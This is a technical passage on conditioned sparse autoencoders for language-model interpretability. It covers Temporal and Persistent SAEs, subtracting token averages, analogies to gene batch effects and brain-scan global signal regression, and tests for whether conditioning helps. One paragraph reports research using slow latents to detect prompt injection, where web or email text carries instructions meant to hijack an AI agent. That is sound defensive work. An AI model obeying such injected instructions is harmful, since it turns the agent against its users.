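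A third test gives better evidence because it includes an intervention on the model. Lubana and colleagues assigned nine words to the squares of a 3 × 3 grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighboring squares, written as a list of words. After enough steps, the model predicts words from neighboring squares, although it could not have learned this particular grid in training. A two-dimensional projection of the predictable codes showed the grid clearly, while the other codes showed it only in part. The researchers then edited the final activation to represent a different square. When they used the predictable codes for this edit, the next-word predictions changed as expected for four of the nine squares, so the model seems to use at least some of this structure.

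### Continuity without subtraction

Temporal SAEs try to find the same kind of long-lasting structure without a predictor. Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20% of the latents for high-level properties and leave 80% for details. The loss has three parts:

- the error when only the high-level latents reconstruct the activation
- the error when all latents reconstruct it
- a contrastive term, which is low if the high-level codes of two adjacent tokens are more similar to each other than to those of tokens from other texts

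The contrast with other texts is necessary because, without it, a code that never changed would be perfectly smooth. All latents together still have to reconstruct the full activation. In Gemma 2 2B, they explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for ordinary SAEs.

Simple classifiers identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, much more accurately from these latents than from ordinary ones. They identified the part of speech about equally well from both. In ablations on a small Pythia model, the balance between these tasks depended on the design. When Bhalla and colleagues gave half of the latents to the high-level group, accuracy rose by 0.09 for the question and fell by 0.08 for the part of speech. Comparing each token with a random earlier token instead of the previous one had a similar effect. Removing the contrastive comparison lowered accuracy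 by 0.07 for the subject and 0.10 for the question.

Bhalla and colleagues used Temporal SAEs to study a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. Latents for formal language, quotations and transition phrases were more active in the rejected answers because those answers were often longer. Harmful answers tended to be long and compliant, while many of the preferred ones were short and irrelevant. The researchers found this correlation because the list of latents still included properties of whole answers.

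Persistent SAEs let training decide how long each latent should last. Luo and colleagues give every latent a state h, which combines its previous state with its new activation a:

h at this token = λ × (h at the previous token) + (1 − λ) × a

The decoder reconstructs the activation from h instead of a. Each latent has its own learned coefficient λ, between 0 and 0.999. A latent with λ = 0 behaves like one in an ordinary SAE. With 16,384 latents, the method adds only 16,384 parameters.

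The encoder still receives the full activation, with nothing subtracted beforehand. But λh from the previous token is a prediction, and the new activations have to supply only what it lacks. A Tokenized SAE similarly adds its table at the decoder and leaves the encoder's input unchanged. Here, though, the prediction uses the same latents as the code, so a researcher can read it without extra tools. The prediction also can't be negative, and when the topic changes, the old state takes several tokens to fade.

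On Gemma 2 2B, Persistent SAEs explained 73% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The Persistent SAE's decoder reads about 560 nonzero states per token, though most are small leftovers. With only the 20 largest states, it explained 69%, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE under the same limit. Most latents were short-lived, with a median λ of about 0.13 in the small Pythia model. Latents were more persistent in larger models, and the median reached 0.34 in Pythia 12B.

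The slowest 1% of latents tracked the subject of a text. In a Gemma example that joined sentences on four subjects, the similarity between their states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. The gap was 0.14 for the high-level group of a Temporal SAE, and 0.03 for the activations a of the same slow latents. The accumulation thus produces most of the separation, though some of it comes from averaging, as with the predictable codes.

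Luo and colleagues also tested whether slow latents could help detect prompt injection, in which text from a web page or an email contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. They trained a classifier at the end of the suspicious text and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast latents detected the injection best at first, but slow latents kept the signal longer. The main reason is probably that slow latents activate again because the language model still represents the injection, rather than that they carry over state from earlier tokens. Among the slow Gemma latents listed as examples in the paper, the highest λ is 0.918. Without new activations, a state with that λ halves about every eight tokens and falls to 0.1% after about 80. Only far more persistent latents could carry the signal for 350 tokens without activating again.

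Wang and colleagues' objection to Temporal SAEs also applies to Persistent SAEs, because the dictionary still has to represent token details in both methods. But both keep long-lasting properties among the latents, where a researcher can find them.

### How strong should the predictor be?

A better predictor leaves a smaller remainder, which makes the SAE's task easier. In the extreme case, the predictor is the language model itself and the remainder is zero. But the researcher has then gained nothing, because everything that needed explaining is now inside the predictor.

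| Predictor | Input | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Token table for GPT-2 | the current token | 39 million |
| Linear map for Pythia 1.4B | one earlier activation | 4 million per pair of layers |
| Attention layer retrained by Luo and colleagues | the current and all earlier activations | 1.07 billion |

A predictor's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. The token table has more numbers than the linear map, but each entry depends on one token and a researcher can look it up. To understand the linear map, a researcher can multiply a latent's direction at layer 6 by A and compare the result with the original direction. If the two are similar, the map mostly copies the property the latent represents forward, but if they differ, the map contains a computation that researchers still have to explain, such as the step from "France" to "Paris".

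The attention layer is much harder to understand. When Luo and colleagues used it on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the predictor was almost seven times as large as the model it was meant to help explain. The combined code had about 2,700 nonzero entries per token on Pythia and 3,700 on Gemma, compared with about 20 for an ordinary SAE. Lubana and colleagues point out that these entries vary together. In their models, the predictable codes of a text effectively span only 20 to 30 directions, compared with about 400 for the novel codes. They also found that a much smaller attention layer reconstructed activations about as well. A researcher could study those few directions instead of thousands of entries, but the directions would not have the readable labels that make SAE latents useful.

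The choice of predictor also determines what kind of latents remain. Removing the token leaves the SAE with more of the context, and removing what the context predicts has the opposite effect. Lubana and colleagues measured this by splitting activations into slowly and rapidly changing parts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the codes of ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.35 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part, while the novel codes scored 0.19 and 0.75. Events, speaker roles and the grid of words showed up most clearly in the predictable part. A researcher who subtracted that part and read only the sparse latents would therefore get a list even more focused on individual words than an ordinary SAE provides.

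Poduval and colleagues chose a linear map partly because it keeps the remainder easy to interpret. They warn that a nonlinear predictor might discard information that matters for interpretation, and say their experiments don't settle which predictors are acceptable. A reasonable rule is to use a predictor only if the researcher already understands its output or doesn't need to explain it. Removing what the context predicts suits a researcher who wants to find the tokens at which a text changes direction. For learning what the text is about, it would be better to remove the token, or to use a Temporal or Persistent SAE.

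## How removal hides real features and creates false ones

Researchers add the known component back to the reconstruction before measuring the error, so subtracting it can damage a feature without lowering explained variance. The damage takes several forms, and geneticists and neuroscientists have seen most of them in their own data.

### A feature that usually accompanies a token

Suppose a feature adds a vector v to the activation on 90% of the uses of token A and 10% of the uses of token B, and the two tokens are equally common. Measured along v, half of the activations are 1 and half are 0, so the variance is 0.25. The token averages, 0.9 and 0.1, are each 0.4 from the overall average of 0.5. Subtracting each token's average therefore removes 0.4² = 0.16 of the variance, or 64%.

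| | Share of all tokens | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, feature present | 45% | 1 | +0.1 |
| A, feature absent | 5% | 0 | −0.9 |
| B, feature present | 5% | 1 | +0.9 |
| B, feature absent | 45% | 0 | −0.1 |

An ordinary SAE can represent this feature with one latent that fires on half of the tokens. After subtraction, firing on a typical use of A would reduce the squared error by only 0.01, so an SAE with a tight budget will probably represent only the two rare cases. This takes two latents because codes can't be negative. The one along v fires on the uses of B that have the feature and misses 90% of the feature's occurrences. The one along −v fires on the uses of A that lack the feature, and a researcher who reads its examples might describe it as an unusual sense of A.

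The reconstruction still looks excellent. The two latents are active on only 10% of tokens and leave an error of 0.009, or 3.6% of the feature's original variance. The subtraction would look better in a comparison at a fixed budget.

The loss shrinks quickly as the association weakens. It is 16% if the feature accompanies 70% of the uses of A and 30% of those of B, and 4% if the shares are 60% and 40%. Subtraction also leaves rare features mostly intact. If a feature is present on 2% of the uses of half the vocabulary and absent elsewhere, subtraction removes about 1% of its variance.

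The exceptions are a feature's most typical words. A cooking latent trained on remainders would still fire on "the" and "and" in recipes, because those words don't indicate the topic. But 80% of the uses of "oven" are in cooking text, so only 0.2v would remain on that word. The latent would barely fire on words like "oven", which would make it easiest to recognize.

A researcher can find the features at risk by training an ordinary SAE first and calculating how much of each latent's variance the token explains. This only covers features that the ordinary SAE has found. After subtraction, the researcher can also add the stored vector back when reading a latent:

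strength of the feature = v·m(c) + code along v

For token A this gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 when the feature is present and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 when it is absent. The formula requires v to have length 1 and be nearly orthogonal to the token's own vector. Otherwise v·m(c) also includes part of the token's identity.

Another remedy, if the researcher has a rough label for the feature, such as the document's topic, is to average the token's activations separately over texts with and without the feature, then weight the two averages equally. In the example, both tokens would get a value of 0.5 along v, which the SAE's bias can absorb. Fitting the table jointly with the SAE is less certain to help, because the data alone don't determine whether v belongs to the token or to the SAE's code.

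### Properties that the token determines

A token's first letter is the same at every occurrence, so subtracting the token averages removes any direction for "starts with o" entirely. It also removes any direction for whether a token is a number or a punctuation mark, and much of the information about its part of speech.

Models may represent such properties as directions that thousands of tokens share. In their study of dense latents, Sun and colleagues cite earlier work linking SAE latents to the current token's first letter. They also looked for latents that track parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B. For many dense latents in the early layers, they could predict fairly well when the latent would fire by checking whether the token was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The predictions scored about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

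If a user asks a model for the first letter of "oven", the later layers probably get the letter from the activation at "oven". A researcher who traces the answer through a conditioned SAE will find that it came from the table entry for "oven". This is correct but explains little, because the entry is one unlabeled vector that combines the word's spelling, its meaning and everything else about it that stays the same across contexts.

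The first letter of the next token depends on context. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 114 latents that mainly raise or lower the scores of tokens that start with a particular letter. Most of this next-letter signal should survive subtracting each token's average activation, except where the current token largely determines the next one.

Dooms and Wilhelm argue that the table helps with this kind of analysis because it separates what is related to the token from what is related to the context. They also argue that researchers could use it as an intermediate embedding table, perhaps a more meaningful one than the model's own. But the table doesn't divide the token-related part any further, so researchers have to do that in a second step, for example by averaging the entries of all tokens that start with "o" and subtracting the average of all entries.

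Training a small dictionary on the entries would be more general. Each token would count once, so common tokens could not dominate training as they do with an ordinary SAE. The researcher could then change one direction that the entries share and check whether the model's answer changes. The extra work is worthwhile for first letters because the usual benchmark for feature absorption relies on them, and an SAE trained on remainders has no latents for them.

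### Names that span several tokens

After Dooms and Wilhelm removed the token directions from the encoder, the Golden Gate Bridge latent mentioned earlier tended not to fire on "Golden", "Gate" or "Bridge", which made it harder to interpret.

A likely reason is that the encoder needs both the token and the context to detect the name. Suppose a latent fires when its encoder score exceeds 1. At "Bridge" in the full name, the token contributes 0.6 and the earlier words contribute 0.7, so the latent fires. At "towers" in a later sentence about the bridge, the context alone contributes 1.2. Removing the token directions lowers the score at "Bridge" to 0.7, so the latent still fires on "towers" but not on the name. Lowering the threshold below 0.7 would make the latent fire on the name again, but also in other contexts that only vaguely suggest the bridge.

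Dooms and Wilhelm mention this anecdotally in a reply to a comment, without firing rates or a comparison with an ordinary SAE. It doesn't count against the final Tokenized SAE, whose encoder receives the full activation, but it is a reason to be cautious about subtracting the table before the encoder. Anyone who tries that could collect a few hundred names of people, places and products and check whether the latents fire on each part of a name.

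Dooms and Wilhelm expect a table to reduce another kind of splitting, in which an ordinary SAE sometimes learns a latent for one token in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematics. With "the" stored in the table, the SAE can represent the rest with a general latent for mathematics. They think the remaining splits will mostly be between more specific topics, which they consider less harmful, but they have not tested this.

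### Words whose meaning depends on context

Subtraction assumes that a token contributes the same vector everywhere. Suppose that "bank" has its financial meaning in 90% of its uses and means the side of a river in the other 10%. Let f and r be perpendicular directions of length 1 for finance and rivers. The average for "bank" is then 0.9f + 0.1r, apart from what is common to both meanings, and the remainders are:

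- financial use: f − (0.9f + 0.1r) = 0.1f − 0.1r
- river use: r − (0.9f + 0.1r) = 0.9r − 0.9f

Other words in a passage about rivers have a remainder close to r, so a general river latent can reconstruct only half of the squared length of the remainder at "bank". The SAE needs either another latent for −f or a special latent for "bank" beside a river. Token latents can therefore return as latents for a token in its less common sense. The −f part is also misleading, since nothing in the original activation pointed away from finance.

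Context can also change how much of the token's own vector remains in the activation, so subtracting the average removes too little of it in some contexts and too much in others. Even when this variation has a single cause, such as later layers overwriting the token, the leftovers point in a different direction for each of 50,000 tokens, so no single latent can represent them. The encoder might fix this by computing one number for each activation and multiplying the table entry by it. This would also guard against subtracting too much of an isolated-token vector.

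Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed note that a known source of variation can affect some samples differently from others or interact with other factors. They say it is then sometimes better to treat the source as unknown and estimate it from the data. The equivalent for an SAE would be to leave words with several common meanings out of the table and let the latents represent them.

For most words the leftovers are probably small. In the noun-verb experiment by Houghton and colleagues, the interaction accounted for much less of the variance than the word itself. But a small share of the variance can still take up many latents if it consists of separate leftovers for thousands of words.

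Interactions can also involve the surrounding text instead of the token. Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposite latents in Gemma's middle layers whose meaning seems to change from text to text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They pushed activations along such directions and asked a language model which of the two topics the resulting text resembled. The model was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the example passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A stored vector for each topic would do little to remove such a direction, because the direction has no fixed meaning to average.

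### Unbalanced batches in gene data

Geneticists know the overlap problem as an unbalanced design. Laboratories process samples in batches, and each batch shifts the measurements a little. The usual correction subtracts the average of each batch. If i is the batch and j the group that a sample belongs to, such as a treatment, then Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, write the result as

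corrected value = effect of group j − average group effect in batch i + noise

When every batch contains the same mix of groups, the second term is constant and harmless. Otherwise, the correction usually shrinks the differences between groups, as in the example with tokens A and B.

Removing known structure can also create false differences. Nygaard and colleagues simulated one gene in three groups that were unevenly spread over two batches. Two groups had the same true average, and the third had a lower one. After they subtracted each batch's average, all three groups appeared to differ.

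The same thing can happen to activations. Suppose a direction for formal language has the value 2 in contracts and 0 in invitations and recipes. Half the uses of "party" are in contracts and half in invitations, so the average value for "party" is 1. All uses of "cake" are in recipes, so the average for "cake" is 0. After each word's average is subtracted, "party" in an invitation has the value −1 and "cake" in a recipe has 0. Invitations now seem less formal than recipes, although the model represents them as equally informal.

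Many geneticists tried to avoid this by estimating the batch and group effects together and subtracting only the batch effects. This preserves the correct difference between groups on average, but Nygaard and colleagues found that later tests underestimate the uncertainty in that difference. In one of their designs, the first batch has one sample from group 1 and five from group 2, and the second batch has the reverse. An ordinary test on the corrected data compares six samples with six, but only comparisons within a batch are informative, so the variance of the estimated difference is 1.8 times as large as the test assumes. In large samples, this would raise a 5% false alarm rate to about 14%. The factor of 1.8 depends only on the proportions of each group in each batch, so it is the same for 1,200 samples as for 12.

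Nygaard and colleagues also reanalyzed data from a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which some batches contained only one of the two drugs. After a correction that preserved the treatment effects, they found 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs. When they left the data uncorrected and included the batch in the statistical test, they found 11. The original researchers had processed the data differently, so 2,011 is not their published result. In a second dataset with a more even design, they found 1,003 genes with the correction and 377 with the batch included in the test. When they replaced the real measurements with random numbers, the correction also led to too many small p-values.

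A balanced design avoids both problems, and Nygaard and colleagues consider a moderate imbalance acceptable. For an unbalanced dataset, they recommend including the batch in the final analysis. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* calls this a "one-step" method because correction and analysis happen together. A Tokenized SAE is roughly a one-step method, while subtracting token averages before training is a two-step method.

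Ordinary text is a highly unbalanced design, because many words occur mainly in one kind of document. SAE training can't use the correction that preserves group differences, since the groups are the unknown features, so exaggerated confidence is mainly a risk for researchers with labels. For example, they might estimate token vectors while preserving the difference between toxic and harmless passages, and then test which latents differ across a few hundred passages. They could avoid the error by including the token in that test.

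Leaving batches uncorrected is also risky. *Reassessment of Reliability and Reproducibility for Triple-Negative Breast Cancer Subtyping* looked for unknown subtypes in tumor data from several sources, a task closer to dictionary learning. Without correction, each dataset formed its own cluster, but removing the differences between measurement platforms made the clusters less stable.

### Negative correlations in brain scans

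Functional MRI tracks blood oxygenation in many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. To find regions that work together, researchers choose one region, the seed, and correlate its signal with that of every other voxel. Breathing and heartbeat affect the signal almost everywhere at once, so many researchers use regression to remove the global signal, the average over all voxels at each moment, from every voxel. Several influential studies that did so reported two large networks with opposite activity, one more active at rest and the other during demanding tasks.

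In 2009, Murphy, Birn and colleagues showed in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations* that the procedure itself produces negative values. Let Sᵢ be the signal of voxel i, g the global signal, βᵢ a regression coefficient and xᵢ the remainder:

Sᵢ = βᵢg + xᵢ

The average of the Sᵢ is g and the coefficients average exactly 1, so the remainders of the N voxels must add up to zero at every moment. Multiplying that sum by the seed's remainder x₁ and adding over time gives

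x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃ + … + x₁·x_N = −x₁·x₁

The seed's covariances with all other voxels therefore have a negative sum, regardless of brain activity. Murphy and colleagues state this result for correlations, which is slightly too strong. If four remainders are a, 0.1a, 0.1a and −1.2a, the correlations of the first with the others are 1, 1 and −1, and their sum is positive. Murphy and Fox (2017), in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression*, more carefully state that the regression coefficients on the seed average exactly zero, while the correlations are only approximately centered on zero.

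Murphy and colleagues scanned 12 resting adults and measured how each voxel's activity correlated with a seed region in the network that is active at rest. Before the correction, at most 0.59% of any person's voxels had a clear negative correlation with the seed. Afterwards, the average was about 5%. In simulations where every voxel had the same wave with small differences in timing, about half of the voxels correlated negatively with the seed after the correction.

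They also tested what happens when the global signal contains the activity of interest. Eight people watched a flickering checkerboard, in some conditions while holding their breath at set times, which raises the signal throughout the brain. When the visual and breath-holding responses peaked together, the global signal correlated with the visual task at 0.61, and removing it eliminated much of the visual response. When people only watched the checkerboard, the correlation was 0.08 and removing the global signal changed little. The correlation almost exactly predicted how much the visual response changed (r = 0.98). This supports measuring how much an SAE feature overlaps with the known variables before subtracting anything.

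Fox had defended the method in another 2009 paper, and he and Murphy later wrote their consensus article together. They agree that the mathematics requires negative values. But it doesn't determine where in the brain they occur, whether they occur in the same places in different people, or whether they are significant across a group. Some researchers have also found networks with opposite activity without removing the global signal. In one experiment, two regions of rats' brains had opposite activity when the animals were awake, whether or not the signal was removed. Under anesthesia the opposition was absent even after removal, so removal alone can't have produced it. However, recordings from electrodes placed directly on the brain did not confirm some of the negative correlations that appeared after the global signal was removed.

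Murphy and Fox also list benefits, such as removing the effects of head movement and a better match with the brain's anatomical connections. They conclude that the method is not inherently right or wrong, and that the best choice is the one that predicts what the researcher wants to know. Many reviewers ask for results with and without the correction. Murphy and Fox generally support this, but warn that a finding that appears only after the correction isn't necessarily an artifact, because the global signal may have hidden it. Similarly, latents that appear only after conditioning aren't necessarily artifacts.

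Subtracting token averages has the same mathematical consequence. The remainders of all occurrences of one token add up to zero, so each has a negative total similarity to the rest. If the remainder of "oven" in a contract points away from that of "oven" in a recipe, that isn't evidence that the model represents the two as opposites. Isolated-token vectors avoid this constraint because they are not averages of the data. Brain researchers can similarly record breathing and heartbeat separately and remove only their effects. Murphy and Fox note that avoiding the mathematical constraint doesn't remove all problems of interpretation. This applies to isolated-token vectors too, because they can also contain features that the researcher wanted to find.

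Pairs of opposite latents are especially suspect after a subtraction. Sun and colleagues score each latent by comparing it with every other latent, multiplying the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and keeping the highest product. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, even in ordinary SAEs with nothing subtracted. If conditioning turns "feature present" into a mixture of small positive and large negative values, many sparser latents should gain an opposite partner too. Comparing the scores with and without conditioning would test this.

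The global signal also carries information. *Topography and behavioral relevance of the global signal in the human brain* reports that differences between people in the signal's spatial pattern are related to their life outcomes and psychological function. Removing the signal can therefore distort comparisons between groups. In *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013) compared people with autism to matched controls and found that removing it changed which pairs of regions had the strongest correlations and reversed the direction of differences between the groups.

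A researcher who compares a language model before and after fine-tuning could make the same mistake. Suppose fine-tuning adds a "caution" direction with strength 1 to 80% of the uses of a word, and the original model never has it there. If the researcher subtracts each model's own token averages, the remainder along that direction on the other 20% of uses is −0.8 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original. The fine-tuned model then looks less cautious on the uses where nothing has changed. Subtracting the same stored vectors from both models' activations prevents this error.

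### Corrections that undo earlier corrections

A researcher may want to remove several known variables one after another. This can bring back what an earlier step removed. In the unbalanced example used earlier to divide variance between token and position, token A had the value 5 once at position 1 and 9 three times at position 2. Token B had the value 1 three times at position 1 and 3 once at position 2. Subtracting the token averages and then the position averages gives:

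| | Average of A | Average of B | Average at position 1 | Average at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 8 | 1.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| After subtracting token averages | 0 | 0 | −1.13 | 1.13 |
| After also subtracting position averages | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

Most occurrences of A are at position 2, so the second step lowers A more than B. The difference between the tokens returns with the opposite sign, and token identity now explains 52% of the remaining variance. An SAE trained on these values could learn token latents, even though the researcher had supposedly removed token identity.

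Brain researchers have documented this problem in their own software. They often correct a scan for head movement, breathing and slow drifts in separate steps. Each step is a projection that makes the data orthogonal to one set of unwanted signals. If two sets overlap, the second projection moves the data out of the space the first one produced. *ENIGMA HALFpipe*, which describes a program for processing scans, warns that regressing out recorded disturbances after filtering the data can reintroduce frequencies the filter removed.

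Estimating all effects in one regression fixes this. In the example, it makes the average for each token and each position zero. The researcher can instead repeat the two steps, and in the example each round reduces the leftover token difference to a quarter of its previous size. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, repeating the steps is probably easier than solving the full regression.

Scaling can have a similar effect. In the example with the feature on 90% of the uses of A, the remainders along v are +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise, so they average zero. If activations varied only along v, rescaling every remainder to length 1 would raise that average to +0.8. Real activations vary along many other directions, so the change would be smaller. Dividing all remainders by the same number keeps the average at zero.

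Even a correct joint regression guarantees zero correlation with the removed structure only over the dataset as a whole. *Sliding windows analysis can undo the effects of preprocessing* (2024) describes this problem for scans that researchers clean and then analyze in short time windows. A disturbance can be uncorrelated with the cleaned signal over the full recording but correlated with it within a single window.

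For an SAE, any set of texts that differs from the training data is the equivalent of a window. Subtracting the average for "oven" leaves no cooking component on average in the original corpus, but it leaves −0.8v on every "oven" in a collection of repair manuals. A latent for "not about cooking" could then fire throughout the collection. A researcher can detect this offset by averaging the remainders of common tokens in the new texts. Computing new token averages for those texts would remove the offset, but the remainders would differ from those the latents were trained on, so the latents' old descriptions might no longer be accurate.

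## Testing whether conditioning helped

A single reconstruction score can miss all of these failures, so a researcher who has conditioned an SAE needs several tests. The reconstruction tests are a sensible place to start, because failing them can make the more laborious tests unnecessary.

### A fair comparison

Suppose a conditioned SAE for GPT-2 has 12,288 latents, a table of 50,257 token vectors and a budget of 32 active latents. The table adds one more vector on every token, so the ordinary SAE should get a budget of 33. Its number of latents depends on what the researcher wants to match:

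| What the ordinary SAE matches | Latents | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | 12,288 | 19 million |
| Number of parameters | 37,416 | 57 million |
| Number of vectors, including the table | 62,545 | 96 million |

Each latent has as many parameters as two table entries. If the conditioned SAE beats only the smallest of these SAEs, its advantage may come from the extra vectors. This is the unresolved objection to Tokenized SAEs.

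Both sides should also train on the same text. For *SAEBench*, a widely used set of SAE tests, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained their SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Large dictionaries learn more slowly, so the researcher should compare the SAEs at several points and keep training until the gap between them stops changing. The text used to estimate the known component also counts as training data, so all scores should come from other text. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend comparing SAEs at several sparsity levels between 20 and 200 active latents, because many scores depend on sparsity.

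One training run per version isn't enough. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four SAEs that differed in a single setting, each from three random seeds. On several standard measures, a different SAE scored best for each seed. The difference between a conditioned and an ordinary SAE may be larger than this variation between seeds, but the researcher needs at least three seeds per version to tell.

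The comparison also needs a baseline that uses the known component and no latents. A score that this baseline can reach is not evidence about the dictionary.

### Reconstructing the remainder

Explained variance of the full activation includes the known component's share, so the researcher should also score the remainder separately, and do so for both SAEs. Let m̂(c) be the average of an SAE's reconstructions for token c. Then

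explained variance of the remainder = 1 − Σ‖(x − m(c)) − (x̂ − m̂(c))‖² / Σ‖x − m(c)‖²

This formula measures only how well an SAE reconstructs the variation around the token averages. If the conditioned SAE scores no higher than the ordinary one, conditioning has not freed any capacity.

Poduval and colleagues report both scores for their Residualized SAEs on Pythia. The SAEs explain 70% to 83% of the remainder, so they contribute to the reconstruction beyond what the linear maps provide. But Poduval and colleagues don't report cross-entropy for the maps alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in predictions comes from the latents at each layer.

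A small change to the usual loss measure would answer this. Karvonen and colleagues compute

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

where H is the model's normal cross-entropy, H* is its cross-entropy with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its cross-entropy with the activations set to zero. Suppose these are 3.2, 3.5 and 11. The score is then 96%. If the known component alone gives a cross-entropy of 6.2, using that in place of H₀ lowers the score to 90%, and this is the share of the remaining damage that the latents repair.

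Even a good score on the remainder doesn't show that the SAE found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs one latent per direction and the correct sparsity budget. When some features were much more frequent than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most frequent.

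### Planting features

A researcher can use the same idea to look for features that conditioning has damaged. This requires varying how closely a planted feature is tied to a token, which none of these studies does.

One way to plant a feature is to choose two groups of equally common words and a random direction v. The researcher adds v to the real activations at a share p of the first group's occurrences and 1 − p of the second's. Subtracting token averages then removes a fraction (2p − 1)² of the feature's variance, as in the earlier example with tokens A and B. The researcher has to plant the feature before estimating the known component, since otherwise the averages won't include it.

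There are two ways to measure recovery, and the test needs both. Korznikov and colleagues compare directions, using the cosine similarity between a planted feature and the nearest decoder column. Chanin also checks whether a latent fires at the right times, using

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a latent's firings where the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent fires. In that example, where p was 0.9, the latent along v matched the feature's direction exactly and had perfect precision, but its recall was 10%, which gives an F1 of 0.18. A test that compared only directions would count this feature as recovered.

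If F1 falls as p rises in the conditioned SAE but not in the ordinary one, conditioning has damaged features. At p = 0.5, where token averages remove nothing, the conditioned SAE should do at least as well as the ordinary one, because it has more of its budget available.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) presents two planted features together and tests whether the active latents are the union of those that fire for each feature alone. This test doesn't suit TopK SAEs, where one latent has to switch off whenever another switches on. The equivalent test for conditioning is to plant one feature on many different words and check that the same latent fires each time.

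Planted features are useful for comparing two SAEs but not for estimating how many real features either has found. In a simpler version of Korznikov and colleagues' test, where all features were equally frequent, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, but on real activations they showed no comparable advantage over the other SAE types.

### Probing for labelled concepts

Tests on real concepts require labeled texts. In the *SAEBench* version of sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues average each latent over the tokens of a text. For a concept such as "written by a nurse", they select the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept. They then train a logistic regression on those k averages and report its accuracy on new texts. The suite contains 35 such tasks from five datasets.

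For a conditioned SAE, the researcher should train three classifiers to detect a concept: one on the latents, one on the known component and one on both. If the classifier on the known component succeeds but the one on the latents fails, conditioning has moved the concept out of the latents. If only the classifier on both succeeds, conditioning has split the concept between the two. If all three fail but a classifier on the ordinary SAE's latents succeeds, the concept is missing from the conditioned SAE's reconstruction or spread over too many latents to find.

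Averaging over a text makes this test too easy for a token table to pass. The average of the table entries depends only on which words the text contains, and that is often enough to identify its topic. The same problem arises with untrained models. Karvonen and colleagues found that classifiers using the activations of a randomly initialized Pythia model reached 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the trained model.

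Probing one token at a time avoids this. For example, the researcher can take words that can be nouns or verbs and use each word equally often in both roles. A token table then can't do better than 50%, so any higher accuracy has to come from the latents.

Chanin repeated each test five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B to measure how large a difference in score must be to be meaningful. Two accuracies must differ by at least 0.035 with one latent and 0.012 with five. A version with 113 datasets lowers these thresholds to 0.004 and 0.008, and was the most reliable measure in the audit. The thresholds include only the noise of the test itself, and variation between training runs adds to this noise.

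Good SAEs can also be hard to tell apart with this test. On artificial data, nearly all of Chanin's trained SAEs detected single features with over 99% accuracy from 16 latents, although the average similarity between their directions and the true feature directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Restoring the known component

A classifier can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model needs what conditioning removed, the researcher can adapt the sufficiency and necessity tests of Makelov and colleagues. If B is the strength of GPT-2's preference for the correct name, the two scores are

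sufficiency = B(reconstruction) / B(normal)

necessity = 1 − |B(average + error) − B(average)| / |B(normal) − B(average)|

"Average" is the overall average activation and "error" is the reconstruction error. In their data, B(normal) is about 3.3. If B were 0.3 with the average alone and 0.6 with the average plus the error, necessity would be 0.9, so the error would contain little information needed for the task.

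With a conditioned SAE, the researcher measures sufficiency three times. The first run uses the latents and replaces the known component with its overall average, the second uses the known component without latents, and the third uses both. If the scores were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, the full reconstruction would be good, but an explanation based on the latents alone would miss most of the behavior. If the third score is low while an ordinary SAE scores well, conditioning has lost something that adding the known component back doesn't restore.

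Adding a stored vector could also help just by bringing the activation closer to what the later layers normally receive. To check this, the researcher can add the vector of a different but similar token instead. If the behavior returns just as well, its recovery didn't depend on the identity of the token.

### Deleting latents

*SAEBench* also contains the two deletion tests that Poduval and colleagues used. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents most important for one class, such as a profession:

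score = drop in accuracy for that class − average drop for the other classes

If accuracy falls by 0.20 for dentists and by 0.03 for other professions, the score is 0.17. Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that has learned to confuse gender with profession, deletes the latents tied to gender and tests it on balanced data:

score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

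The best possible accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.74 and the best possible is 0.95, the score is 0.4.

Both tests put a conditioned SAE at a disadvantage because its stored vectors for "she" and "his" carry information about gender, and deleting latents leaves those vectors in place. The researcher can rerun each test, this time also removing the gender direction from the stored vectors. If the score recovers, the gender information was in those vectors.

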